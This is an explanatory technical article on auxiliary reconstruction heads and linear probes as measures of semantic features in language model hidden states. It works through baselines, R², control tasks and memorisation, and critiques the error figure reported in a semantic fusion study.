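# Auxiliary reconstruction heads as probes of semantic features in language models

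## What is an auxiliary reconstruction head, and what is it meant to show?

An auxiliary reconstruction head is a small neural network attached to a language model. It takes the numbers that the model computes internally for a word and outputs a list of properties that a person can understand, such as whether the word is a noun or how positive it is. Researchers attach such heads for two reasons. Training a head together with the language model can give the model a more useful internal organisation, and the accuracy of the head's output can serve as evidence about what the model's internal numbers contain. The second use relies on inferring from a small error in the head's output that the properties are present inside the model, but several other things can also produce a small error.

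### Hidden states and feature vectors

A language model first splits text into tokens, the units it processes. The sentence "Alice cooks the meal, very good." has eight tokens if every word and punctuation mark counts as one. The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes every vector using information from other tokens. The hidden state, h, is the vector for one token at one layer. It typically has hundreds or thousands of entries, and nobody has assigned a meaning to any of them. The model uses the last layer's hidden states to compute a score for each token that could come next.

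Each entry in a feature vector, s, has a meaning fixed in advance. Suppose the entries are noun, verb, adjective, positive sentiment and strength, each running from 0 to 1. The vector for "meal" is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the vector for "good" in "very good" is (0, 0, 1, 1, 0.8). *Semantic Fusion with Fuzzy-Membership Features for Controllable Language Modelling* (Huang and Raza, 2025) assigns the value 0.8 to "very". These numbers come from a word list, a set of rules or human annotators, not from the language model. The first four entries for "good" follow from the word itself, but the fifth depends on the word before it and can't be determined from "good" alone.

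### The head and the linear probe

The head computes

ŝ = σ(MLP(h)),

where the hat marks a prediction. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron. In its simplest form it multiplies h by a matrix of weights, sets any negative results to zero (an operation called ReLU), and multiplies what is left by a second matrix. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), then squeezes each result into the range from 0 to 1.

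A linear probe leaves out the middle step:

ŝ = Wh + b.

The probe predicts each feature as a weighted sum of the entries of h plus a constant. Sometimes it ends with a sigmoid, or with a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For a hidden state of 128 entries and five features, the probe has 645 adjustable numbers, while a head with 128 units in its middle layer has 17,157.

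To train either reader, a researcher runs the language model on text with known feature vectors, and an optimiser adjusts the reader's weights in small steps to bring ŝ closer to s. For each feature, the linear probe learns one direction in the space of hidden states along which the feature rises. The head can learn a far larger set of functions, including ones that combine entries of h in ways no weighted sum can. The researcher then measures the reconstruction error on text not used in training. If the head outputs (0.1, 0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6) for "good", the squared errors are 0.01, 0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04, and their mean is 0.02. Averaging this value over all test tokens gives the mean squared error, or MSE.

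### Measuring a model and changing it

If the language model is frozen, it does not change while the head learns. Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, course material on interpretability, describes how to train and test a probe: run the model on labelled text, save the hidden states, fit the probe to them without changing the model's weights, and test it on held-out data. The same steps work for a head. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They stopped the probe's error signal from flowing back into the network, so a probe could run without affecting the network, even during the network's training.

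Joint training removes that block. The head and the language model minimise a single loss,

L = L_LM + λL_aux,

where L_LM measures how badly the model predicts text, L_aux measures how badly the head predicts the features, and λ sets how much the second counts. The signal that reaches the hidden state is then the sum of two gradients, ∂L_LM/∂h and λ∂L_aux/∂h. The second gradient moves h in whatever direction makes the features easier for the head to recover, and the layers below adjust their weights accordingly.

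Suppose a model trained only on text would discard the strength of "very" by its last layer. A head trained to read that layer with the model frozen would do badly on the fifth feature. If the model and head were trained together, the head's error on that feature would penalise the model for discarding the strength, so the model would probably keep it. The head's low error would then accurately describe the jointly trained model's hidden states, but it would not be evidence about those of the text-only model.

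Alain and Bengio added passive probes to Inception v3, an image classifier that already has an auxiliary branch whose errors help to train the network. They also considered training a network so that some layers became useless to linear classifiers, and noted that in that case "we are no longer dealing with non-invasive probes".

### Where heads and probes come from

Joint training is the older practice. In *Multitask Learning*, Caruana (1997) trained small networks on a main task while extra outputs shared the same hidden layer. One network learned to steer from a simulated strip of road 32 pixels wide while also predicting eight other quantities, including the number of lanes and the position of the road's edges. Its steering error was 15.9% lower than that of the best network trained on steering alone, although both received the same images. In another task, finding doorknobs in pictures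 from a robot's camera, a person created the extra targets by clicking on door edges and jambs. These hand-labelled targets closely resemble today's feature vectors. Caruana also gave an objective for nearest-neighbour methods that has the same form as the joint loss: performance on the main task plus λ times performance on each extra task.

Caruana used extra outputs to improve accuracy, and the paper explicitly sets aside whether people can understand what the network learns. The extra outputs helped because they reshaped the hidden layer. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use such outputs to measure what a hidden layer represents, because the outputs change what they are meant to measure.

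Researchers began probing finished representations later. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the practice to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Alain and Bengio used linear probes on image models in 2016.

The closest early match to a reconstruction head's real-valued targets is the "diagnostic classifier" of Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*. They trained a recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time, to solve arithmetic written out in words, and wanted to know whether it worked out each bracket separately or kept a running total of the whole expression. In "(five minus ((two minus three) plus seven))", the first method holds −1 after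 the word "three" and the second holds 6. They used a linear reader to predict both quantities from the hidden states. Its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running total and at 0.52 with the bracket values, and Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network roughly follows the running-total method. The comparison is stronger evidence than the 0.95 alone, because both predictions used the same kind of reader and the same hidden states, so the reader's own ability can explain the gap only if running totals are intrinsically easier to compute.

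### Three meanings of "encode"

Belinkov notes that probing studies often use words such as "quality", "readability" and "usability" without defining them. The word "encode" is similarly ambiguous. Saying that a hidden state encodes a feature can mean that some probe could recover the feature, that a simple probe can recover it, or that the model uses it.

The statement is very weak if it is a claim about some possible reader. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) treats probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount that knowing the hidden state reduces uncertainty about the feature. Under a mild assumption, the word representations of models such as BERT contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does, because processing cannot add information and these representations lose none that matters. In this sense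 the hidden states encode nearly anything that the text determines, including properties that nobody would expect a language model to use. Alain and Bengio give the example of a photograph of a lion printed as raw hexadecimal code, which contains all the information in the picture but in a form that a person could not use.

The definition therefore has to include simplicity. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes a probe as a function from a family fixed before the experiment, and a feature is decodable only relative to such a family. The choice of family matters in practice. In ResNet-50, another image classifier, Alain and Bengio's linear probes misclassified 99% of validation images from the raw input and 31% from the last block of layers. Information about the image can only stay level or fall along that path, but the part that a weighted sum can extract grew substantially.

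Saying that a model uses information is a claim about the model's own computation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) summarises a criterion from the philosopher Harding, which requires that the system use the information carried by a pattern of activations to perform its task. A reader's error score doesn't measure this directly, because it compares the reader's output with the true features and doesn't take the model's output into account.

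A hidden state with two entries is enough to separate the three. Let h₁ be 1 when the adjective is "good" and 0 when it is "bad", and let h₂ be 1 when "not" comes before it and 0 otherwise. The four combinations are "bad" (0, 0), "good" (1, 0), "not bad" (0, 1) and "not good" (1, 1), all equally common. Suppose the model's next-token scores depend only on h₁, so that it predicts an exclamation mark after "good" and a full stop after "bad", with or without a preceding "not".

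The phrase as a whole is positive when exactly one of the two entries of h is 1, as in "good" and "not bad". No weighted sum can express this rule, and the best linear probe outputs 0.5 for every phrase, with an MSE of 0.25. An MLP with two hidden units can compute ReLU(h₁ + h₂) − 2·ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), which equals 1 for the positive phrases and 0 for the others. Rescaling this expression before the sigmoid brings the head's error arbitrarily close to zero. Yet the model does not use the phrase's polarity, since its prediction stays the same when changing h₂ turns "good" into "not good".

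| Feature | Linear probe (MSE) | MLP head (MSE) | Does the output depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adjective is "good" | 0 | about 0 | yes |
| "Not" comes before it | 0 | about 0 | no |
| The phrase is positive | 0.25 | about 0 | no |

The head's error is the same in all three rows. To reconstruct the phrase's polarity, the head combined two pieces of information from the hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, would call such a feature "computable from" the representation rather than encoded in it. The middle row shows that even a perfect linear probe for a feature doesn't establish that the model uses it. A real model could also use a feature that isn't linearly decodable, since its later layers are nonlinear and could combine the information.

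Whether a model "uses" a hidden state also depends on whether its output means the chosen answer or the probabilities. In a counterexample from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the hidden state is a binary label Z, and the model's scores for two possible answers are 0 and Z − 2. The first answer always has the higher score, so the model's choice never reflects Z. But the probabilities do, since the second answer gets about 12% when Z is 0 and 27% when Z is 1.

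### From low error to encoding

Hupkes and colleagues infer that if a reader predicts the values accurately, the network is computing that information. Huang and Raza draw a similar conclusion from a jointly trained head, taking its low error as confirmation that the hidden states encode their semantic features. Hupkes and colleagues also say that low accuracy suggests the information is missing. That does not always hold, since the linear probe in the toy example failed on a feature that the hidden state fully determined.

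The forward inference, from low error to features encoded in the model, has more alternative explanations. The low error may mean little, because most entries of a typical feature vector are zero and a constant guess would also come close. The head may also have learned the features itself. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe for grammatical category that relies mainly on which word is present and gets the category as a by-product. A head could similarly recognise "good" and store in its own weights the fact that this word is a positive adjective. Control tasks, which replace the true features with random ones, measure how much a head can memorise in this way.

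Joint training may also have put the features into the hidden states, as with the strength of "very", or the features may have come from the input. Huang and Raza's model receives the feature vector alongside the text, so its head could be recovering something that the researchers supplied. Caruana and de Sa faced the same problem earlier, in *Promoting Poor Features to Supervisors*. They experimented with features that served as both inputs and outputs, and had to stop their networks from learning to copy the values from input to output.

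Finally, the model may carry a feature that has no effect on its output, which researchers test by changing the feature inside the model. Probes can sometimes recover information that a trained language model's answers don't reflect. In one condition of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), with about 50 candidate answers, a linear probe on the last layer recovered the right answer on 73.9% of the trials that the model got wrong. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found a similar gap early in the training of Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, whose hidden states distinguished singular from plural subjects before its predictions did. According to the paper, a probe can use whatever direction best fits its labels, while the model's output layer can compare two verb forms only along the difference between their rows of weights. Until the hidden states vary along that difference,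 the model's choice of verb cannot reflect whether the subject is singular or plural.

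## How low is a low reconstruction error?

Huang and Raza report that their auxiliary head reached a mean squared error of 0.0087 on features that run from 0 to 1, or a root mean squared error of about 0.09. The same error could be excellent for one set of features and worthless for another, because a feature that barely changes from token to token is easy to predict without looking at the hidden state. To judge the result, a reader needs the error of a predictor that has no access to the model. Huang and Raza don't give one, but they describe their sentences and features closely enough for a reader to estimate it.

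### The semantic fusion study

Huang and Raza designed semantic fusion to give a language model an explicit channel for the meaning of each word, which a user could later adjust to control the model's output. They tested it on artificial sentences. Every clause follows one template: subject, verb, "the", object, comma, intensifier, adjective, final punctuation mark. An example is "Alice cooks the meal, very good." The vocabulary has five subjects, five verbs, five objects, four intensifiers and ten adjectives, five positive and five negative. Each sentence has a 0.6 probability of gaining a second clause that refers back to the subject with a pronoun. The training set has 8,000 sentences and the validation set has 1,200. Six of the ten adjectives, including "great" and "terrible", appear only in validation.

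The feature vector has 22 entries, counting the features the paper lists. Thirteen are binary and mark nouns, verbs, adjectives, subjects, objects, syntactic heads, the start of the sentence, the end of the sentence, commas, question marks, capital letters, pronouns and references back to the subject. The other nine are graded, with low, medium and high versions of positive sentiment, negative sentiment and strength.

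For the graded features, Huang and Raza borrow from fuzzy logic, in which something can belong to a category to a degree. The degree is

μ(x; c, τ) = 0.9^(|x − c|/τ),

where x is the word's score for the property, c is the centre of the category, and τ sets how slowly membership falls with distance from the centre. The centres are 0.2 for low, 0.6 for medium and 1.0 for high, and τ is 0.35. A word list fixes the sentiment score, so x for positive sentiment is 1 for a positive adjective and 0 for every other word. For strength, x runs from 0.2 for "slightly" through 0.5 for "moderately" and 0.8 for "very" to 1.0 for "extremely", and an adjective takes the value of the intensifier before it.

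The language model is a transformer with four layers and hidden states of 128 entries. It receives the feature vector as an extra input, and the auxiliary head reads its final hidden states. The joint loss has a third term:

L = L_LM + 0.5·L_aux + 0.01·L_uni.

Here L_LM spreads 2% of the target probability evenly over the vocabulary to discourage overconfidence, and L_aux is the binary cross-entropy between the head's output and the true features. L_uni, which Huang and Raza call the uniformizer, applies where the next word is an adjective and penalises the model for giving unequal probabilities to adjectives of the same polarity. The baseline is the same transformer with the uniformizer but without the semantic channel or the head.

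The fusion model predicted text somewhat better, with a perplexity of 2.152 against the baseline's 2.249, a fall of 4.3%. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token, and is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. Without the six unseen adjectives, the perplexities were 1.431 and 1.511. The gap was widest after the first pass through the data, at 5.474 against 8.346. Exclamation marks became much easier to predict, with cross-entropy falling from 4.42 to 2.88 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), while "great" became harder, rising from 6.87 to 8.95.

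These perplexities are suspiciously low. The baseline's cross-entropy was about 0.003 nats on both "slightly" and "very", so it gave the correct word a probability of about 99.7%. If the sentence generator picks among the four intensifiers evenly and at random, a model that sees only earlier words can't average less than ln 4, or 1.39 nats. If it picks subjects, verbs and objects the same way, the perplexity of a one-clause sentence should be at least about 2.0, even if the model predicts every other token perfectly. Both of the figures without unseen adjectives are well below that. The generator's choices may be more predictable than the paper suggests, but it seems likelier that the model had access to the word it was predicting. Huang and Raza describe the model as encoder-only, a design that normally uses text in both directions, and they leave causal models, which use only earlier text,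 to future work.

The strength feature could also leak the sentence's final punctuation to the fusion model. Huang and Raza optionally raise it by 0.2 when the sentence ends in an exclamation mark, a clue the baseline lacks. The 4.3% gain is therefore weak evidence about ordinary next-word prediction.

The reported error of 0.0087 is an average over all 22 features and all validation tokens except padding. Huang and Raza base their claim that the model encodes these features on this figure, which they say "quantifies how well those semantics are encoded". They don't report the error from always predicting the mean, or the errors for individual features. They also didn't train a version without the head, and list such ablations as future work. The fusion model differs from the baseline in both its extra input and its head, so the perplexity gain can't be credited to the head.

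### Putting an error on a scale

The mean predictor ignores the hidden state and outputs each feature's average for every token. Its MSE on a feature equals that feature's variance, and no other constant has a lower MSE. For a binary feature that is 1 on a fraction p of tokens, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and 0.09 when p = 0.1.

Dividing a head's squared error by the mean predictor's gives the unexplained variance:

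U = Σ(s − ŝ)² / Σ(s − s̄)² = 1 − R²,

where s̄ is the feature's average and the sums run over test tokens. A perfect head has U = 0, and a head no better than the mean predictor has U = 1. It can be worse than that. The documentation for scikit-learn's *r2_score*, a function in a widely used Python library, gives an example with true values of 1, 2 and 3. Predicting 2 every time earns an R² of 0, and predicting 3, 2, 1 earns −3, so U is 4. *Beyond Decodability* reports the same ratio for the reverse task, in which a regression predicts hidden states from features.

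A control task supplies another baseline: the same reader trained on shuffled targets. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained readers to locate cities from a language model's hidden states for their names. For BERT, an MLP missed by 4,195 km on average. When they assigned the coordinates to cities at random, trained the MLP again and repeated this ten times, it missed by 8,057 km. They define

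probe error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the shuffled task),

which here is 0.48. They prefer it to a raw error for regression because a properly baselined figure is easier to interpret, and 4,195 km is a good example of a number that means little alone. The ratio also exposes failures. A linear reader that predicted countries' populations from Word2Vec, an older set of word vectors, scored −0.24, so it did worse with the real populations than with shuffled ones.

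Probe error reduction and R² can disagree because a reader trained on shuffled targets usually does worse than the mean predictor. It fits chance patterns in the training set that don't hold in new data. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, predicted 58 psychological properties of words, such as concreteness and emotional tone, from hidden states. With shuffled values, their readers' R² ranged from −0.58 to −0.01. At −0.58, the shuffled reader's squared error is 1.58 times the mean predictor's. A reader that only matched the mean predictor on the true values would have an R² of 0 but a probe error reduction of 1 − 1/1.58, or 0.37.

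When Liétard and colleagues predicted cities' coordinates from BERT's hidden states, their linear reader was more accurate than their MLP, with an error of 3,780 km. But it had the lower probe error reduction, 0.45, because its error on shuffled coordinates was also smaller. R² measures how well a reader predicts a feature. Probe error reduction is better suited to showing that the reader learned from the pairing of hidden states with features, so it makes sense to report both.

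### What a constant guess would score

The mean predictor's score on the semantic fusion data is a calculation from the published formulas, not a result from the paper. The calculation assumes a one-clause sentence of ten tokens (the eight in the template plus start and end markers) with one adjective, which is equally likely to be positive or negative.

The distances to the three centres are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 for a token with no positive sentiment (x = 0), and 0.8, 0.4 and 0 for a positive adjective (x = 1). One token in twenty is a positive adjective, so each feature's average is close to its value for the other tokens.

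| Positive-sentiment feature | Value for other tokens | Value for a positive adjective | Constant guess | MSE of the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.942 | 0.786 | 0.934 | 0.0011 |
| Medium | 0.835 | 0.887 | 0.837 | 0.0001 |
| High | 0.740 | 1.000 | 0.753 | 0.0032 |

The membership values are surprisingly close together. With these settings, the membership function is at least 0.740 for every score between 0 and 1, so "the" has a membership of 0.740 in "high positive sentiment" and "wonderful" has 1. Their memberships in the medium feature are nearly equal.

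The last column averages about 0.0015. The same calculation applies to negative sentiment, so predicting a constant for each of the six sentiment features gives an MSE of about 0.0015 across all six. That is roughly a sixth of 0.0087, even though this predictor outputs the same numbers for "good", "bad" and a comma.

Strength varies a little more, because both the intensifier and the adjective have nonzero scores. Suppose that the four intensifiers are equally common, all other tokens score 0, and there is no adjustment for exclamation marks. Predicting constants then gives an MSE of about 0.0029 on the three strength features. The nine graded features add (6 × 0.0015 + 3 × 0.0029)/22, or about 0.0008, to the MSE over the whole vector.

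A head could therefore recover the thirteen binary features perfectly, fail completely on sentiment and strength, and still have an overall MSE of 0.0008. The actual MSE is about eleven times as large. It can't show that the hidden states encode sentiment, because replacing useless sentiment predictions with perfect ones would lower the MSE by far less than the head's total error.

The head still did much better than chance on the vector as a whole. In the ten-token sentence, most binary features are 1 on exactly one token and have a variance of 0.09. The noun feature has a variance of 0.16 if both the subject and the object count as nouns, and the feature for question marks has a variance of 0.03 if a third of sentences end in a question mark. Pronouns and references back don't occur in a single clause, so their features contribute nothing. The sum of these variances divided by 22, plus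 0.0008 from the graded features, is about 0.046, which is the MSE from always predicting each feature's mean. The head's MSE of 0.0087 is about 19% of that, so the head explains roughly 80% of the variance.

This estimate doesn't depend much on the details. Giving 60% of sentences a second clause of eight tokens, with a pronoun as subject, moves the mean predictor's MSE to about 0.047. Counting only objects as nouns moves it to 0.043. The explained share stays between 80% and 82%.

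But about 98% of the mean predictor's error comes from the binary features, so the 80% figure almost entirely reflects performance on those features.

| | Head A: constants for all graded features | Head B: perfect on all graded features |
|---|---|---|
| Overall MSE | 0.0087 | 0.0087 |
| Variance explained, nine graded features | 0% | 100% |
| Variance explained, thirteen binary features | 83% | 81% |

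Huang and Raza's published numbers are consistent with either Head A, which has no information about whether an adjective is positive or negative, or Head B, which has all of it. Their MSE does support the claim that their head recovered a good part of the grammatical features, such as which token is the verb and which is the comma.

### Rare features and narrow ranges

MSE makes the sentiment features look easy to reconstruct both because they are rare (only one token in twenty is a positive adjective) and because they have a narrow range.

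For a rare binary feature, the variance p(1 − p) is close to p. If a feature is 1 on one token in a thousand, the mean predictor has an MSE of about 0.001, which looks good next to 0.0087. In the ten-token sentence, a head that always predicted "not a question mark" would be right on about 97% of tokens and have an MSE of 0.033, but its R² would be slightly negative because the mean predictor has a slightly lower MSE.

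A feature's MSE scales with the square of its range. The medium positive-sentiment feature moves by only 0.052 between a neutral word and a positive adjective, so its MSE is about 370 times smaller than that of an equally well predicted 0-or-1 feature with the same frequency. Rescaling a feature from 0–1 to 0–6 multiplies every squared error by 36. In *Prediction is not Explanation*, Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) warn that feature scaling heavily influences MSE. R² avoids this problem because rescaling a feature multiplies the head's squared error and the mean predictor's by the same factor.

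Herasimchyk and colleagues worked with feature norms, which are tables of properties that people associate with words. One of their tables, the McRae norms, covers 541 nouns and 2,526 features but contains only 7,259 noun–feature pairs. If every pair counted as 1 and every other cell as 0, a predictor that output zero for everything would have an MSE of 7,259/(541 × 2,526), or 0.0053. That is lower than 0.0087, and the predictor would have failed to name a single property of any noun. (The actual table records how many people out of 30 listed each property, so its raw numbers are on another scale.)

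For such tables, Herasimchyk and colleagues instead compare the ten features with the highest predicted values for each word with the word's listed features. On the McRae norms, their readers had an F1 score of about 0.25. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of true features found. They point out that MSE would penalise a reader that ranks the right features highest but gets their values badly wrong.

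They still found MSE useful for detecting overfitting. In some cases, the gap between training and test MSE showed that the reader was overfitting even though F1 stayed steady. The error on unseen McRae words was lowest with 25 units in the reader's hidden layer, whereas earlier work had typically used between 50 and 300.

Rarity and range also affect what a head learns. When the loss is a sum over features, it falls most when the head improves on features with large errors. Perfectly predicting the medium positive-sentiment feature would lower the MSE over the full vector by less than 0.00001. Cross-entropy weights the errors somewhat differently but has the same general problem.

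### Why the cross-entropy doesn't reach zero

Huang and Raza measure their head by MSE but train it with binary cross-entropy. For a true value y and a prediction p,

BCE(y, p) = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

If y is 0 or 1, the loss approaches zero as p approaches y. With a graded target it can't. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives p = y, so the best prediction is the true value, but the loss at that point is

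−[y ln y + (1 − y) ln(1 − y)],

which is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability y. For a target of 0.74 this is about 0.57 nats. A head that outputs exactly 0.74 whenever the target is 0.74 still incurs that loss on every token.

The floor for a whole feature vector can be substantial. For "the", all thirteen binary features are presumably 0 and add nothing to the floor, while each of the three graded groups has the values 0.942, 0.835 and 0.740. Averaged over the 22 features, the lowest possible loss for this word is about 0.17 nats. A training loss that levels off at 0.17 might therefore look like a failure to learn, even though the head could be perfect.

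The floor can also make a failed head hard to detect. On the high positive-sentiment feature, a perfect head would have an average loss of about 0.544 nats in the ten-token sentence, and the mean predictor about 0.559. Using all the information about positive sentiment in that feature would therefore lower the loss by only 0.015 nats, or less than 3%, which is easy to miss on a plotted curve.

Subtracting the floor from the loss solves this. The remainder is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another, which is zero when the prediction is exact. The floor depends only on the targets, so it doesn't affect the gradients or harm training. It also isn't part of the 0.0087, because that figure is an MSE, and a perfect head has an MSE of zero for both graded and binary targets.

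### What a report should contain

The most useful addition to an overall MSE is an R² for each feature. An average R² doesn't show which features failed, and it depends heavily on how the features are weighted. For example, a head that was perfect on the thirteen binary features and constant on the nine graded ones would score 0.59 under scikit-learn's uniform average, which counts every feature equally, and 0.98 under its variance-weighted average.

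Computing R² by comparing every entry in the vector with one overall average is even worse. The graded features are always above 0.74 and the binary ones are mostly 0, so much of the pooled variation is between features and would exist even if every token were identical. By the same calculation as before, the mean predictor would have a pooled R² of about 0.75 on the semantic fusion data, and the actual head would have about 0.95.

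A feature that never varies in the test set needs separate treatment, because its variance is zero and R² is undefined. By default, scikit-learn reports 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 otherwise. A head that ends in a sigmoid never outputs exactly 0, so on a feature that is always 0 it could be off by only a millionth and still score 0.

Even an R² for each feature can mislead if the baseline is too weak. Suppose a head can identify adjectives but can't distinguish positive ones from negative ones, so it outputs the midpoint between the positive and neutral values for every adjective. In the ten-token sentence, this gives an R² of 0.47 on each of the six sentiment features, because half of the adjectives are positive and word class is almost enough to rule out the other tokens. A fair baseline for sentiment would therefore include word class. Equivalently, a researcher could compute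 R² on adjectives alone. The constant guess then has an MSE of about 0.008 on the sentiment features, and a head has to separate the two polarities to beat it.

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) sets a stricter standard for models trained on recordings of brain activity. A feature counts as encoded only if its R² on validation data passes a threshold and also exceeds the R² for shuffled targets and for random numbers by a margin fixed in advance. The researchers choose the best layer on the validation data and report its score on separate test data, which matters because the best of many layers will score well partly by luck.

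The test should also include words that the head hasn't seen. A random split of tokens puts "good" in both the training and test sets, thousands of times each. Tikhomirova and Wulff split by word, so they always compute R² on new words. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) also splits by word when it predicts how similar two words' hidden states are. It subtracts an average hidden state computed from the training words only, since an average over all words would carry information about the test set. Huang and Raza's validation data include six adjectives that the head hasn't seen, but they report only an overall error that includes these words. Reporting the errors on them separately would help, although the model also receives the features of unseen adjectives as input.

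Testing a probe on new words from the same source may not show whether it works on other sources. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), linear probes predicted language learners' proficiency from the hidden states of Qwen3-4B, an open language model. On texts from the collections used for training, the errors stayed fairly small at every layer. On other collections, they grew very large from around layer 27, and the rescaled predictions became more evenly spread across the proficiency levels.

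Many published heads come without a baseline or errors by feature. In *semantic-features*, Ranganathan, Jha and colleagues (2025) released 117 MLP heads that predict feature norms from the hidden states of BERT and two related models. They selected each head by its validation MSE, but their paper gives neither a baseline nor errors by feature. In their main example, "London" scores 1.19 for lifelike movement in "I sent London the letter" and 0.43 in "I sent the letter to London", on a scale of 0 to 6. Without the head's usual error on that feature, it's hard to say whether a difference of 0.76 for one word is large. Their wider test, on 450 pairs of sentences, is more convincing. The average shift in person-like features went the expected way in all but 3 of 36 combinations of model and layer, and random errors in the heads would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern.

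Finally, each score should come with an uncertainty interval. A head's R² varies with its random initialization and the test data, and it varies most for rare features because the test set contains few positive examples. Tikhomirova and Wulff average 50 estimates for every combination of feature, model and layer. *Beyond Decodability* repeats two experiments with ten additional random seeds and finds 95% intervals less than 0.002 wide for differences in unexplained variance. Huang and Raza fix their random seed and report single values. An interval for their head should come from resampling whole sentences, because the tokens in a sentence depend on one another.

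*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) reports a result whose interval changes the conclusion. Its probe uses a model's hidden states to predict where the model is sensitive to misleading shortcuts in physics problems. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen sensitive case above a randomly chosen insensitive one. It beats a classifier based on word counts by 0.11, but it beats a simpler baseline, the model's own uncertainty about its answer, by only 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141. Because that interval includes zero, the paper can't distinguish the probe from the uncertainty baseline on the 135 groups of problems in its test.

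## Could the head have learned the features itself?

A head can reach a low error even when the hidden states encode only which word is present, because it can store each word's features in its own weights. The researcher supplied those features in the training targets, so recovering them from the head doesn't show that the language model treats "good" like "great" and unlike "bad".

### A table for 40 words

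An MLP can store such facts simply. One unit in its middle layer can respond only to hidden states that point in the direction typical of "good", because ReLU sets its output to zero for all others. The weights from that unit to the output then hold the features of "good". A middle layer of 1,000 units can store 1,000 such entries, or more if several units together recognise a word.

A linear probe has no such units, but with a small vocabulary it can store any table too. Huang and Raza's artificial sentences use about 40 different tokens, counting pronouns, punctuation and markers, and their hidden states have 128 entries. Suppose for the moment that each token always has the same hidden state. Let these be the rows of a matrix H, with 40 rows and 128 columns, and let the feature vectors be the rows of a matrix S, with 40 rows and 22 columns. The probe needs weights W such that HW = S. If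 the rows of H are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, then

W = Hᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹S

solves the equation exactly, whatever numbers S contains. A researcher could shuffle the table so that "cooks" had the features of a comma, and the probe would fit it just as well. Ending the probe with a sigmoid changes little, since large weights can bring its output as close to 0 or 1 as necessary.

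Linear independence is a weak condition. Forty vectors drawn at random in 128 dimensions satisfy it with probability 1, so the language model could meet it without having learned anything. A linear probe lacks the capacity to fit arbitrary features only when there are more words than hidden dimensions. With 1,280 equally common words and random features, the best linear fit from 128 dimensions explains about 10% of the variance on average, because there are ten times as many words as dimensions.

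In a real model, the hidden state for "good" also changes from sentence to sentence, and the probe has to ignore that variation. If context moves the hidden states within only k of the 128 dimensions, the probe can give those dimensions no weight and store its table in the rest. The remaining dimensions can be enough for 40 words if k is at most 88. If context moves the hidden states in every direction, the fit is only approximate. Some features, such as the strength of "good", also depend on context, and a table with one entry per word can't capture them.

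Huang and Raza's data contain few features of that kind. Subjects and objects come from separate lists, and a word's sentiment never changes, so the word alone determines nearly every feature except an adjective's strength. Under the assumptions used above for the mean predictor, a table of each word's average feature vector would have an MSE of about 0.00007. The table has no entries for the six adjectives that appear only in validation. If it uses the overall average for those, and all ten adjectives are equally common, its MSE rises to about 0.003. Huang and Raza's head had an error of 0.0087, about three times as large, so their result gives no evidence that the hidden states contain anything beyond the word's identity.

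### Measuring how much a probe can memorise

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the standard test for this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, drawn from the real distribution over 45 tags, and used that tag at every occurrence of the word. Nothing about a word's meaning or context predicts its random tag, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the tag for each word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

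They trained probes on nearly 40,000 sentences of newspaper text, using hidden states from the first layer of ELMo, an early language model that computes word vectors from context.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

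The linear probe and the large MLP are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the MLP is far better at memorising random ones. Even the linear probe gets 71.2% of the random tags right, probably because a fairly small number of words makes up much of any English text.

Cutting the MLP's middle layer to 10 units barely lowers accuracy on the real tags. Everything the probe passes on must then fit into ten numbers, which are enough to distinguish nouns from verbs if ELMo already places them in different regions, but too few to recognise thousands of words one by one.

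Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time. It didn't improve selectivity here, and slightly lowered it for the MLP in the table. This is probably because dropout is meant to prevent overfitting, and memorising the random tags creates little gap between training and test accuracy when the same words recur in the test set with the same tags. Penalising large weights did help. Training on fewer sentences also helped, because a probe has to see every word to learn the random tags but can learn a general rule from a few examples.

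High accuracy on random tags shows that a probe could have memorised the real ones, but the MLP may well have learned the general rule instead, since that is easier. Low selectivity therefore leaves the source of the probe's accuracy unknown.

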